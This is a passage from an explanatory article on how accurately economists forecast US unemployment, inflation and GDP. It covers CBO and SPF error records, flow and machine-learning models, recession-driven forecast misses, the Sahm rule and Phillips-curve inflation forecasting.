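| Unemployment rate | 1.0 | about 0 | 1.1 | −0.1 |
| Three-month Treasury bill rate | 1.2 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 10-year Treasury yield | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.9 |

The unemployment forecasts begin in 1979 or 1980 and the interest rate forecasts a few years later. For unemployment, the White House and the Blue Chip consensus had the same two-year RMSE as CBO. At five years, the RMSE was 1.2 for the White House and 1.1 for the Blue Chip consensus. CBO (2025) repeated the review and added the SPF.

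CBO's five-year forecasts have an RMSE of only 1.1 points, while forecasts for a single quarter three years ahead miss by 1.9, because CBO scores averages over several years. If it predicts 5% for two years and the rate is 6% and then 4%, its error is zero. The five-year average also includes the first year, which is relatively easy to forecast.

CBO's errors in forecasting unemployment were no smaller than its errors in forecasting the 10-year yield. This isn't a fair test of skill, since CBO doesn't report how a no-change forecast would have done. But much more of the error in the yield forecasts came from bias. A squared RMSE is the square of the average error plus the variance of the errors. The average error accounts for roughly half of that total for the five-year forecasts of the 10-year yield, because CBO, like everyone else, kept overestimating interest rates while they fell for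 decades. For unemployment it accounts for about 1%. Subtracting the right constant would therefore have greatly improved the interest rate forecasts and hardly changed the accuracy of the unemployment forecasts, though forecasters didn't know at the time what that constant was.

### Forecasting the flows

In *The Ins and Outs of Forecasting Unemployment* (2012), Régis Barnichon and Christopher Nekarda forecast how quickly people become unemployed and how quickly they leave unemployment, then work out the unemployment rate that would result.

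In the simplest version, everyone in the labor force is either employed or unemployed. Let s be the monthly rate at which employed people lose their jobs, f the monthly rate at which unemployed people find one, and u the unemployment rate. Unemployment stops changing when the two flows are equal:

s × (1 − u) = f × u

Solving for u gives the rate towards which unemployment is heading:

target = s ÷ (s + f)

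Suppose s is 0.015 and f is 0.30. The target is 0.015 ÷ 0.315, or 4.76%. If unemployment is now 6%, it should fall towards 4.76%, and the formula for next month is:

next month's rate = target + (current rate − target) × e^(−(s + f))

Here e^(−0.315) is 0.73, so 27% of the gap closes in a month. The forecast is 4.76 + 1.24 × 0.73, or about 5.67%. (The formula treats people as moving continuously during the month. As the pool of unemployed people shrinks, a rate of 0.30 means that about 26% of them find a job within the month.)

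At this speed, half of any gap closes in just over two months, so unemployment is usually not far from its target, and a forecast for next year depends almost entirely on what happens to s and f. The flows are most useful when they have just changed. Suppose unemployment is at its target of 4.76% when hiring slows and f drops to 0.25. The target jumps to 5.66%, but unemployment only reaches 4.97% after one month and 5.25% after three. The first month's rise of 0.2 points could be partly sampling error, but a forecaster who also looks at the flows can see that unemployment will probably rise further.

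Economists can estimate the flows from the same household survey that produces the unemployment rate, because it also records how long people have been unemployed. If 10 million people were unemployed last month and 9.9 million are this month, of whom 2.5 million have been unemployed for less than five weeks, then 7.4 million of the original 10 million are still unemployed. The other 2.6 million, or 26%, have left unemployment, which corresponds to an f of 0.30. Some of them will have given up looking rather than found a job, which the two-group version ignores.

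Barnichon and Nekarda forecast s and f using job vacancies and new claims for unemployment benefit, among other things. In tests on past data, their near-term unemployment forecasts had an RMSE about 30% below that of the next-best forecast.

The model did less well when forecasting in real time. In 2014 Brookings, which published the model's monthly forecasts, compared them with the market's expectation just before each jobs report from October 2012 to July 2014. The model matched the published rate exactly six times and the market only once, but both had an RMSE of about 0.2 percentage points. Errors of that size would produce about four exact matches in 22 months by chance, so the model's six was unremarkable and the market's one was unusually low. For the current and next quarter, the model did about as well as the SPF.

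This record covers only 22 months, during which unemployment mostly fell faster than forecasters expected. The flow model could still be better around turning points, where Barnichon and Nekarda thought its advantage was largest. In ordinary times, though, the record shows no sign of the 30% improvement.

### A model with four inputs

Cooper and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston asked how much information a good forecast needs. Their model predicts the change in unemployment from four things:

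change in unemployment over the next h quarters = a + b₁ × unemployment + b₂ × consumer sentiment + b₃ × interest rate + b₄ × credit spread + error

The interest rate is the one the Fed controls, minus expected long-run inflation. The credit spread is how much more interest companies pay to borrow than the government does. Unemployment tends to fall when it is high, and to rise when consumers are gloomy, interest rates are high or lenders are nervous about companies. Cooper and colleagues estimated separate coefficients for each horizon and re-estimated them every quarter, using data from 1966 up to that point.

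They then divided other forecasters' RMSEs by the model's. Above 1 means that the model did better. For 1984–2019, counting from the quarter in which the forecast was made, the ratios were:

| Quarters ahead | SPF | Blue Chip | Fed staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.21 | 1.11 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 1.18 | 1.12 | 1.05 |
| 3 | 1.16 | 1.10 | 1.03 |
| 4 | 1.10 | 1.06 | 1.00 |

The comparison with the SPF is reasonably fair on timing, because the model also used the unemployment rate for the first month of the quarter. Most of the differences could be due to chance, because only the SPF's first two ratios are statistically significant in a Diebold–Mariano test, and only at the 90% confidence level.

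The model's record probably benefits somewhat from hindsight. The credit spread it uses was not published for most of the period. Simon Gilchrist and Egon Zakrajšek introduced it in 2012, when everyone already knew how badly credit markets had behaved in 2008, and it considerably improved the model's forecasts for that recession. After the pandemic, the University of Michigan's consumer sentiment index was far lower than the economy seemed to justify, so Cooper and colleagues replaced it with an estimate from five other series for 2021–2024. The model then beat the SPF and Blue Chip again, but a forecaster in 2021 might not have known that the index needed replacing.

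Cooper and colleagues also used the four inputs to forecast GDP growth, then inferred unemployment from the usual relationship between the two. With so little information, this was much less accurate than forecasting unemployment directly. The RMSE for unemployment was 45% higher one quarter ahead and 30% higher four quarters ahead.

### Machine learning and a very bad month

Gogas (2026), in *4Cast Lab*, ran one of the most recent tests, using monthly US unemployment from January 1948 to September 2025. He fitted each method to data up to early 2010 and tested it on forecasts made from April 2010 onwards. The inputs were the latest 12 monthly unemployment rates and nothing else. Some of the RMSEs, in percentage points, were:

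| Method | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-change forecast | 0.824 | 1.375 | 1.711 | 2.000 |
| ARIMA | 0.968 | 1.870 | 2.742 | 2.805 |
| Random forest | 0.816 | 1.252 | 1.518 | 1.678 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.835 | 1.230 | 1.469 | 1.614 |
| Method chosen before the test | 0.901 | 1.654 | 2.312 | 2.323 |

ARIMA is a standard statistical model that extrapolates a series from its past values and forecast errors. Random forests and gradient boosting combine many decision trees, which group similar past months and predict from what happened next in each group.

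At one month, none of the ten methods Gogas tried improved on the no-change forecast by more than 1%. At twelve months, gradient boosting improved on it by 19%, but past performance would not have led a forecaster to choose it. When Gogas picked a method by its performance before 2010, he got linear models at every horizon, which did 9% to 35% worse than forecasting no change. After allowing for the number of methods tried, luck alone would produce a best result this good at twelve months about 12% of the time. Gogas treats the idea that tree-based methods work at long horizons as a hypothesis to test on new data, which seems right.

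Most of the squared error in this test comes from April 2020, when unemployment jumped from 4.4% to 14.8%. A no-change forecast missed by 10.4 points that month. The square of that error is 108, which is 86% of the total of about 126 for all 185 one-month forecasts. Without April 2020, the RMSE falls from 0.82 to 0.31. Leaving out all of March to December 2020 lowers it to about 0.15, not much more than the 0.13 points we would expect from sampling error alone.

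So we can learn very little about forecasting skill from the one-month test. No method could have succeeded in one of the months without knowing about the pandemic, and in most of the others there was little room for improvement.

The pandemic probably also explains much of the 19%. In April 2020, the no-change forecast for April 2021 was 14.8%, but the actual rate was about 6%. The decision trees were trained on data in which unemployment never exceeded 10.8%, so they could hardly predict anything higher. This is usually a weakness, and Gogas found that trees did badly on other series that drift beyond their past range. Here it happened to help, because unemployment quickly came back down. ARIMA presumably extrapolated part of the jump.

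The methods can be useful. Gogas also tried them on 59 monthly series from an earlier forecasting competition. ARIMA's RMSE there was typically 23% lower than the no-change forecast's one month ahead, but only 5% lower twelve months ahead.

Failing to find a significant improvement is weak evidence that none exists. In a simulation with 60 test months, Gogas's procedure detected a strong predictable pattern, which explained 30% of monthly changes, only 36% of the time. It detected a weak pattern, which explained 5% of monthly changes, 5% of the time. But when he simulated random walks and reported whichever of ten models did best on the test data, a third of the data sets produced an apparent success by chance.

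### Why another test found that machine learning works

Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas trained a neural network on a large set of economic series from FRED. From 2001 onwards, it forecast unemployment better than the SPF and several other models. Their test differs from the one in Gogas in almost every important way, which may explain why the results seem to conflict.

The Dallas test ended before the pandemic, so no single month could dominate the results. The network also used much more than past unemployment. Each forecast drew on four observations from the previous year for every series, including prices, production and foreign data. By contrast, the forecasts from Gogas's methods could not have reflected a credit crunch or a fall in vacancies until unemployment itself began to change.

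The benchmarks also differ, and beating the SPF isn't the same as beating a no-change forecast, though before 2008 the SPF was harder to beat. Beating the SPF is also not very surprising, since Cooper and colleagues did it with four inputs and no machine learning. The Dallas result is good evidence that the SPF panel leaves some useful information unused, but weaker evidence that a neural network is the best way to use that information.

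Timing could also account for some of the advantage. A model that uses complete quarterly averages uses about six more weeks of data than the SPF panelists had for the same quarter, and FRED's standard files contain revised figures that the panelists did not have. If the economists also chose the number of layers and other settings that gave the lowest errors in the test period, the network would look more accurate than it is, for the same reason as Gogas's lucky third.

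A fair test would give the network, the four-input model and a no-change forecast the same real-time data on the same day, fix every setting in advance, and report the results with and without 2020.

### What jobless claims and internet searches add

Americans who lose their jobs can claim unemployment benefit, and the government publishes the number of new claims every week. The figure for the survey week is available about two weeks before the jobs report. New claims are an early but imperfect measure of s in the flow model.

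If weekly claims for unemployment benefits rose from 220,000 to 300,000, there would be about 350,000 extra claims over a month, or 0.2% of the labor force. Even if none of these people found work immediately, the unemployment rate would rise by only 0.2 percentage points, which is about the smallest monthly change that the household survey can reliably detect. Small movements in claims therefore help little in forecasting next month's published rate, though large ones are much more useful, particularly if they last. Claims also miss people who are new to the job market, many who quit, and anyone who stays unemployed because companies have stopped hiring.

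*Forecasting the U.S. Unemployment Rate* (Montgomery, Zarnowitz, Tsay and Tiao, 1998) included new unemployment insurance claims in its models and reported significant improvements on existing methods. It also used models that behave differently in expansions and contractions, and combined their forecasts with those of the Survey of Professional Forecasters (SPF), so the improvements can't be attributed to claims alone.

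Internet searches might reveal job losses sooner than new benefit claims do, or pick up people who can't claim benefits. Francesco D'Amuri and Juri Marcucci tested this in *The Predictive Power of Google Searches in Forecasting US Unemployment* (2017), using an index of how often people searched for jobs. Models with the index were more accurate than most of those without it, including models with new claims, and their advantage grew the further ahead they forecast. But the advantage was largest at the start of the 2008–09 recession and leveled off afterwards. Google's data only begin in 2004, so this is essentially evidence from one recession. The index also includes searches by employed people, who may search more when the economy is strong.

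With this many possible inputs, forecasters can easily use too many. Kim (2025), in *Unemployment Dynamics Forecasting with Machine-Learning Regression Models*, compared seven methods using 30 variables and data from January 2020 to December 2024. Job openings and consumer sentiment ranked as the most influential inputs, ahead of jobless claims. But the data cover only 60 months, including the largest spike on record, and the 30 variables include women's retirement age and the number of hospital beds. With so little data, the ranking could easily be due to chance.

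### Germany and Britain

Every month, Germany's Federal Employment Agency asks the heads of its local offices how they expect unemployment to develop. Christian Hutter and Enzo Weber turned the answers into an index in *Constructing a New Leading Indicator for Unemployment from a Survey among German Employment Agencies* (2015). Models with the index forecast unemployment one, two, three and six months ahead significantly better than models that used only past unemployment.

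Their tests were as lenient as the ones Engel and Wu used for exchange rates, so the practical gain may be smaller than the statistical result suggests. But the German figures count people who have registered as unemployed, so they have no sampling error that could hide a small improvement in forecasts one month ahead.

Britain's best-known unemployment forecast was far too pessimistic. In August 2013, with unemployment at 7.8%, the Bank of England said it would not consider raising interest rates until unemployment had fallen to 7%, which it expected to take about three years. Unemployment was already 6.9% in the three months to February 2014, and 4.8% by the third quarter of 2016.

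The three-year forecast was therefore about two percentage points too high. People remember this one forecast because it was so wrong, so it would be unfair to judge the Bank's whole record by it. But the error was only slightly larger than the 1.9 points typical of American forecasts three years ahead.

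## Why do unemployment forecasts fail around recessions?

Unemployment forecasts for the year ahead usually miss by less than a percentage point, but around recessions they can miss by four points or more. Unemployment tends to rise quickly and fall slowly, so a forecaster who expects the recent trend to continue can be accurate for years and then miss badly when a recession begins.

Most of the average error comes from a few years. For the annual averages in FRED's *Infra-Annual Labor Statistics*, a forecast that repeated the previous year's rate would have had an RMSE of 1.35 percentage points from 1998 to 2025. Three of those 28 years (2009, 2020 and 2021) account for 77% of the squared error, and without them the RMSE is 0.69. Professional forecasters do better, but their typical year-ahead error of 0.8 points also overstates the error in most years and greatly understates it in a severe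 recession.

### Fast up, slow down

Unemployment rose from 4.5% in the second quarter of 2007 to 9.9% in the last quarter of 2009, or 0.54 points a quarter. It then fell by only 0.17 points a quarter, to 7.5% in the second quarter of 2013, according to FRED's *Unemployment Rate in the United States (DISCONTINUED)*. The investment consultancy Marquette Associates estimates in *The Asymmetry of Unemployment* (2025) that unemployment rises three to five times faster in recessions than it falls in recoveries. Companies can lay off thousands of people in a few weeks, but hiring often takes years to recover.

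This pattern would produce lopsided errors even if forecasters made no mistakes. Suppose that unemployment falls by 0.1 points in each quarter of an expansion. Every quarter there is a 5% chance that a recession begins, and unemployment then rises by 0.7 points a quarter for at least a year. During an expansion, the expected change over the next quarter is:

0.95 × (−0.1) + 0.05 × 0.7 = −0.06

This forecast is 0.04 points too high 95% of the time and 0.76 points too low the other 5%, when there is a recession. The errors average zero, but recessions account for 95% of the squared error.

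The chance that a recession begins within a year is about 19%, and the expected change in unemployment over that year is close to zero. Unemployment falls by 0.4 percentage points if no recession begins and rises by 2.8 points if one begins immediately. Even a forecaster who knew all the probabilities would therefore predict little change, and that forecast would be slightly too high about four times in five and sometimes far too low.

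Galbraith and van Norden (2019), in *Asymmetry in unemployment rate forecast errors*, found substantial evidence of this kind of lopsidedness in both the SPF and the Greenbook, which contained the Fed staff's forecasts, with notable differences between the two. The lopsidedness tended to increase with the forecast horizon. One plausible reason is that at short horizons forecasters can often see whether a recession has begun, so small, roughly symmetrical errors dominate. At longer horizons, a recession that nobody foresaw has time to begin and get much worse.

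Galbraith and van Norden also examine when the best possible forecasts would have asymmetric errors. Asymmetry alone therefore doesn't show that forecasters are doing anything wrong.

Better models might still help. Rothman (1998), in *Forecasting Asymmetric Unemployment Rates*, found that several models that allow for asymmetry forecast US unemployment better than a standard linear model, although the results depended on how he transformed the data. *Addressing Unemployment Rate Forecast Errors in Relation to the Business Cycle* (2022), from the Dutch research institute CPB, is less encouraging. In US data from the 1960s to the pandemic, every model had its largest errors in recessions, and errors were also relatively large in recoveries. Some models did relatively well in recessions and others in recoveries, but a forecaster would need to know which was coming to choose between them.

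### 2007–2009: everyone missed it

Murat Tasci and Caitlin Treanor of the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland compared four sets of forecasts in *Forecasting Unemployment in Real Time during the Great Recession* (2015). The forecasts came from the SPF panel, the Fed staff, Barnichon and Nekarda's flow model, and a second flow model that assumes unemployment returns to a long-run trend.

| Forecasts made in | Forecast | Outcome |
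|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2007 | No sharp rise from 4.7% | 6.0% a year later, 9.6% after two years |
| Third quarter of 2008 | Never above 6% | 9.9% in the fourth quarter of 2009 |
| End of the recession, Barnichon–Nekarda model only | Above 13% by mid-2011 | About 9% |

The forecasts from the third quarter of 2008 are harder to excuse than those from 2007, when there was little sign of a recession. Unemployment already averaged 6.0% in the third quarter of 2008, the highest level that any of the forecasts allowed for. A year later it was 9.6%, so every forecast for that quarter was at least 3.6 points too low. An error of 3.6 points is six times the SPF panel's typical error at the same horizon between 1985 and 2007.

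Unemployment forecasts made in 2008 failed partly because the GDP data were wrong. In the third quarter of that year, official estimates showed that GDP had grown in both of the previous two quarters. The first estimates for the end of the year put GDP only 0.2% below its level a year earlier, while later revisions put the fall at 2.7%. But Tasci and Treanor also found that unemployment rose by much more than the fall in GDP would normally imply. Even a forecaster with the correct GDP figures would probably have predicted too small a rise.

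The flow models gave no useful warning either. Barnichon and Nekarda thought their approach was most valuable around turning points, but their model missed the rise in unemployment and then predicted that it would last much longer than it did. Once the recession ended, the SPF panel was the most accurate of the four.

### 2020: a shock, then a mistaken recovery forecast

No economic model could reasonably have predicted the jump in unemployment at the start of the pandemic. In the Philadelphia Fed's *First Quarter 2020 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2020), the panel expected unemployment of 3.5% in the second quarter and saw a 14.9% chance that GDP would fall. Unemployment reached 14.8% in April, the highest rate since the monthly data began in 1948, according to Nyhof's *Unemployment Rates During the COVID-19 Pandemic*.

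When the panelists answered the Philadelphia Fed's *Second Quarter 2020 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2020), they already knew about the pandemic and the layoffs, and had to forecast the recovery. The quarterly outcomes below come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), and the annual ones from the Economic Report of the President's *Civilian unemployment rate, 1978–2024* (2025). All figures are percentages.

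| Period | Forecast before the shock | Forecast after the shock | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2020 | 3.6 | 11.0 | 6.8 |
| First quarter of 2021 | 3.6 | 9.3 | 6.2 |
| 2021 | 3.6 | 8.1 | 5.3 |
| 2022 | 3.7 | 6.2 | 3.6 |
| 2023 | 3.9 | 5.1 | 3.6 |

The second forecast for the end of 2020, made only two quarters ahead, was 4.2 points too high. For 2022 and 2023, the forecasts that panelists made before they knew about the pandemic were much more accurate than those they made afterwards. In July, CBO (2020) similarly projected that unemployment would peak at over 14% in the third quarter, but it had already peaked in April.

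The panelists seem to have expected a recovery closer to the normal, slow kind. But most of the people who lost their jobs that April were on temporary layoff, and many went back to work when their employers reopened. Nobody could be sure in May 2020 when vaccines would arrive or how much more the government would spend. That uncertainty could excuse some of the error for 2021 and later, but not the error for the fourth quarter of 2020, because vaccinations and the next large relief package came only at the very end of that quarter.

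The forecasts were still useful, since assuming that unemployment would stay at April's rate would have missed the fourth-quarter figure by 8 points, almost twice the panel's error. The panelists correctly predicted a large fall but badly underestimated its speed and were slow to correct this. By November, according to EconomicGreenfield's *Philadelphia Fed* (2020), they had lowered their forecast for 2022 from 6.2% to 5.2%, which was still 1.6 points too high.

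### 2022–2024: a rise that came late

In late 2022, inflation was high and the Fed was raising interest rates quickly. Many economists expected this to cause a recession. The panel in the Philadelphia Fed's *Fourth Quarter 2022 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2022) put the chance of a fall in GDP at between 43% and 50% for each quarter of 2023. GDP grew in all four. The panel's unemployment forecasts, in percent, were:

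| Period | SPF panel | No-change forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2023 | 3.8 | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Second quarter of 2023 | 4.0 | 3.7 | 3.6 |
| Third quarter of 2023 | 4.3 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2023 | 4.4 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| 2024 | 4.3 | 3.7 | 4.0 |
| 2025 | 4.2 | 3.7 | 4.3 |

The no-change forecast was more accurate than the SPF throughout 2023. A National Association for Business Economics panel did slightly worse than the SPF, expecting 4.5% unemployment by the end of the year, according to CFO Dive. Unemployment did eventually rise, and the no-change and SPF forecasts were about equally wrong for 2024, while the SPF was much closer for 2025. This may be partly luck, because the SPF panel expected the rise to follow a sharp slowdown in 2023 that never happened.

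Economists' unemployment forecasts a year ahead were off by 0.7 points in this episode, slightly less than the typical error since the 1990s and far less than the errors of 2008 and 2020. People remember the episode as an embarrassing failure for economists, whose recession probabilities do look bad.

### 2025 and 2026

The panel has again been too pessimistic, though by a smaller amount. The Philadelphia Fed's *Fourth Quarter 2025 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2025) predicted unemployment of 4.5% in every quarter of 2026. Monthly figures in Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026) average 4.3% in each of the first two quarters, 4.1% in the third, and about 4.05% for October and November. The latest figure available to the panelists was August's 4.3%, because a government shutdown had delayed the data. A forecast of 4.3% throughout 2026 would have been more accurate in every quarter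 so far.

The panelists were also slow to revise their forecasts. In the second-quarter survey they expected 4.5% unemployment for the last quarter of 2026, and they lowered that forecast only after unemployment had fallen to 4.2% in June. Participants in the Livingston Survey, which the Philadelphia Fed runs twice a year, had also expected 4.5% for June. They cut this to 4.3% in the June survey, *Forecasters Predict Steady Real GDP Growth and Steady Unemployment Rate* (2026).

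The SPF panel was roughly right about job growth. It expected employers to add an average of 66,000 jobs a month in 2026, and the average through November was about 71,000. The panel probably didn't expect so few people to be looking for work. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, notes that the labor force shrank by a million over the year to November. If all of those people had stayed in the labor force and been unemployed, the rate would be about 4.6%. That assumption is extreme, since many of them would have had jobs, but the calculation shows that a forecaster can be right about hiring and still be wrong about unemployment.

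Forecasters who take the risk of a recession seriously would also be expected to forecast unemployment slightly too high in a year without one. The panel saw about a one-in-four chance of falling GDP in each quarter of 2026. If panelists report an average of the possible outcomes, their forecasts should usually be too high and occasionally be much too low. If they report the outcome they think most likely, the risk of a recession doesn't explain why their forecasts are too high. We can't tell from the median forecast which they do.

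### The record in other countries

*An Assessment of IMF's Unemployment Forecasts* (Jalles, Loungani and An, 2019) reviewed the International Monetary Fund's forecasts for 84 countries from 1990 to 2015. On average, the forecasts were slightly too low because the IMF failed to predict the sharp increases in unemployment during downturns. The IMF also tended to repeat past errors and to revise its forecasts too gradually.

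The same three economists studied growth forecasts for 63 countries in *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (2018). Forecasters usually realized that a recession year would be different from other years, but they greatly underestimated the recession's severity until the year was almost over. Private and official forecasts were nearly identical, so governments and banks could not have done much better by switching from one to the other.

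Forecasters may be late partly because they wait for unemployment itself to move. Jacobs (2026), in *Examining the Beliefs of Professional Forecasters*, found that news about unemployment and the three-month Treasury bill rate matters most when US forecasters update their short-term forecasts. Unemployment news is particularly important for their forecasts of GDP growth and unemployment. Relying on this news is sensible, but it can't give much warning of a recession that has not yet affected the job market.

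### The Sahm rule

The economist Claudia Sahm proposed a simple rule in 2019 for recognizing a recession early, so that the government could send people money without waiting for an official announcement. It uses only the unemployment rate:

Sahm indicator = average rate over the latest three months − lowest three-month average in the previous 12 months

A value of 0.5 percentage points or more signals that a recession has begun. Averaging over three months reduces the effect of sampling error.

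In July 2024 the indicator crossed the threshold. The unemployment rates for May, June and July were 4.0%, 4.1% and 4.3%. Their average, 4.13%, was 0.53 percentage points above the lowest three-month average in the previous year, which was 3.60% for May to July 2023. The indicator rose to 0.57 in August, then fell to 0.50 in September and 0.43 in October. No recession followed, and unemployment averaged 4.3% in 2025.

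July's figure exceeded the threshold by only 0.03 points, which is well within sampling error. The labor force had also been growing quickly, partly because of immigration, and Sahm warned that this might be distorting the signal. Unemployment can rise because new people are looking for work, even when few companies are laying people off. In 2026, a shrinking labor force could have the opposite effect, holding unemployment down while hiring weakens.

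The rule fits earlier US recessions very well, but Sahm already knew about them when she designed it. The years since 2019 are a better test, and in that time the rule has given one correct signal and one false alarm. The correct signal was of little use because it came from April 2020 data, which the government published in May, when the economic collapse was already obvious.

Even a perfect Sahm rule would only detect a recession after unemployment had risen by half a point, and it wouldn't predict how far the rise would go. Detection can still improve a forecast. In the first quarter of 2008, the quarterly average unemployment rate was already half a point above its 2007 low. Half a year later, professional forecasters still didn't expect it to go above 6%, but it eventually rose to 4.9 points above its first-quarter level.

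### Are turning points as unpredictable as market crashes?

The start of a recession may well be about as hard to predict as a stock market crash. None of the four forecasts from 2007 included the rise in unemployment that followed, and the IMF missed similar rises in many countries. The panel in the Survey of Professional Forecasters thought a fall in GDP was about three times as likely in mid-2023, when GDP did not fall, as in the spring of 2020, when the economy collapsed.

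The comparison with share prices works less well once unemployment has started to rise. Unemployment rose in all seven quarters from the second quarter of 2008 to the end of 2009. Over that period, a one-quarter-ahead forecast that repeated the previous quarter's change would have had an RMSE of 0.40 percentage points, half the 0.80 of a no-change forecast. This is one long recession chosen with hindsight, and the same method would have done badly in 2020. But share prices have almost no such persistence, even just after a crash.

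The risk of a large rise in unemployment also varies over time. In *Labour at risk*, Botelho, Foroni and Renzetti model this risk for the United States and the euro area using economic activity and financial conditions. They find that both the uncertainty and the lopsidedness of changes in unemployment vary, with peaks around the global financial crisis. The volatility of share prices is also partly predictable. In both cases, forecasters may be able to recognize a dangerous period without knowing whether or when unemployment will jump or share prices will crash.

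Recessions should also be easier to predict than market crashes, at least in principle, because a good warning of a recession could remain useful after everyone had heard it, whereas a reliable warning of a crash would stop working as soon as investors acted on it. But good warnings of recessions are hard to identify. The United States has had only 12 recessions since the Second World War, with causes ranging from oil prices to a virus, so even though it is easy to find an indicator that would have predicted most of them, it is hard to know whether it will predict the next one.

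## Are output, inflation and payrolls as forecastable as unemployment, and how much do revisions matter?

A year ahead, unemployment seems easier to forecast than the other main US economic statistics. Economists have struggled to beat very simple rules for inflation, and their forecasts of GDP growth contain little information beyond the next quarter or two. Another problem with GDP and payrolls is that government statisticians keep revising the published figures, whereas unemployment figures are hardly revised and share prices aren't revised at all.

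### Inflation and the Phillips curve

For decades, economists forecast inflation from unemployment, using a relationship called the Phillips curve. When few people are out of work, employers have to offer higher wages, which pushes up prices. In the version popular by the 1990s, inflation rises when unemployment is below a "natural" rate and falls when unemployment is above that rate.

*Are Phillips Curves Useful for Forecasting Inflation?* (Atkeson and Ohanian, 2001) compares three Phillips curve models with a no-change rule, which forecasts that inflation over the next year will equal inflation over the past year. None of the models beat the rule over the previous 15 years, and they were no better than a coin flip at predicting a change in inflation. *The Magic's Gone* (Clement, 2001), a summary for the Minneapolis Fed, reports that the rule was 88% more accurate than the textbook Phillips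 curve and at least 4% more accurate than a model built on 85 economic indicators. Forecasts by the Fed's staff from 1984 to 1996, which drew on judgment as well as models, had errors 1% larger than the rule's.

The relationship between unemployment and inflation had weakened. In data from 1960 to 1983, unemployment of 4% implied that inflation would rise by about one percentage point over the following year. In data from 1984 to 1999, it implied a rise of only a quarter of a point. A forecaster who still relied on the earlier relationship in the late 1990s would have kept predicting a surge in inflation that didn't happen.

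### Smaller errors, less skill

Whether inflation has become harder to forecast depends on what we mean by "harder". Stock and Watson (2007), in *Why Has U.S. Inflation Become Harder to Forecast?*, tested several models on the GDP price index before and after 1984. The RMSEs for average inflation over the next four quarters, in percentage points, work out as follows:

| Forecast | 1970–1983 | 1984–2004 |
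|---|---|---|
| Autoregression | 1.89 | 0.62 |
| No-change rule | 1.95 | 0.58 |
| Phillips curve with unemployment | 1.77 | 0.75 |
| Phillips curve relative to no-change | 0.91 | 1.29 |

The Phillips curve's errors fell by more than half, yet it went from 9% better than the no-change rule to 29% worse.

Stock and Watson explain this by splitting inflation into a trend, which moves permanently, and noise, which lasts for one quarter. The noise has been about equally large since the 1950s. What changed is the trend. Its typical quarterly movement was nearly 1.5 percentage points from the 1970s to 1983 and less than 0.2 after 1990. In this model, the best forecast for the next quarter is:

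new forecast = old forecast + w × (latest inflation − old forecast)

The weight w is about 0.75 in the 1970s and 0.35 from 1984 to 2004. Suppose the old forecast was 3% and inflation comes in at 5%. In the 1970s the new forecast should be 4.5%, because most surprises lasted, but in the later period it should be only 3.7%. With a weight of 0.35, the latest four quarters account for 82% of the forecast, so averaging them, as the no-change rule does, comes close to the best possible forecast from past inflation. The errors are small because the trend hardly moves, which also leaves little for a more complex model to predict.

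People don't trade the rate of inflation as they do shares, but the Federal Reserve may make inflation harder to predict, much as traders do with share prices. If it raises interest rates whenever it expects inflation to rise, it prevents some of the foreseeable rises, and those that remain are mostly surprises. Stock and Watson call a change in monetary policy the obvious explanation for the steadier trend in inflation, but they don't test it, and they warn that obvious explanations are not always right.

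The evidence for a decline in skill isn't conclusive either. Such comparisons have large sampling errors. *Has U.S. Inflation Really Become Harder to Forecast?* also argues that the result depends on the benchmark. It detects little change in forecast accuracy when the benchmark is an autoregression that lets inflation depend on its own future as well as its past.

### What happened when inflation came back

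Stock and Watson cautioned that inflation could change its behavior again, and in 2021 it did. Agyekum and Obese (2026), in *Forecasting in the Fog*, tested seven models against a no-change forecast of annual consumer price inflation, using forecasts from 2007 onwards. They gave the models only the data that were available at the time. Some of the out-of-sample R² values, in percent, were:

| Model | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
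|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregression | −6 | −14 | 12 |
| Phillips curve | −8 | −17 | 18 |
| Random forest | −28 | 3 | 21 |
| Gradient boosting | −16 | 51 | 63 |

All seven models did worse than no-change at three months, but this may be due more to the models than to inflation itself. The annual rate three months from now will share nine months of price changes with today's rate. The two rates will differ by inflation over the next three months minus inflation over the three oldest months in today's rate, which is already known. If monthly inflation varied independently around a steady average, a forecast that used the figures for those three oldest months would have half the squared error of no-change. But the models' inputs were annual rates, which don't reveal the figures for individual months. This problem disappears at twelve months, because today's annual rate covers exactly the months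 that will drop out, and most of the models beat no-change at that horizon.

Gradient boosting does remarkably well at the longer horizons, reducing squared error by 63% at a year, compared with the SPF panel's 40% for unemployment. But most of the large errors come from the surge that began in 2021, so this is largely evidence from one episode. That is probably why the advantage over the Phillips curve is only borderline significant at six months (a p-value of 0.097) and not significant at twelve. Oddly, random forests, a similar method with the same inputs, gained only 3% at six months. Accidentally training a model on outcomes not yet known at the time of the forecast can produce such a gap, so the result needs replicating.

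Gradient boosting also did worse than no-change before inflation peaked at 9.0% in 2022. Three months before the peak, its forecast was 1.1 points too low, compared with 0.4 points for no-change. Like the tree-based methods in Gogas's unemployment test, it can't easily predict values above those in its training data.

### Why GDP growth has so little persistence

GDP counts what a country produces, including goods that go into a warehouse. If companies produce an extra $20 billion of goods for their stockrooms in the first quarter and none in the second, GDP rises by $20 billion and then falls by the same amount, even if customers buy the same amount in both quarters.

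Swings like this account for a lot of the movement in GDP growth. Higgins (2025), in *Forecasting Challenges in Turbulent Times*, shows that quarterly growth had a standard deviation of 2.3 percentage points at an annual rate from 2000 to 2019. Changes in inventories contributed swings of 1.3 points, more than the 1.2 points from consumer spending, which is over two-thirds of GDP.

The comparison with unemployment is also slightly unfair, because economists forecast the level of unemployment but the growth of GDP. The level of GDP is very persistent, so it takes little skill to predict that next quarter's GDP will be within 1% of this quarter's. An error of one point in annualized quarterly growth is an error of only about 0.25% in the level.

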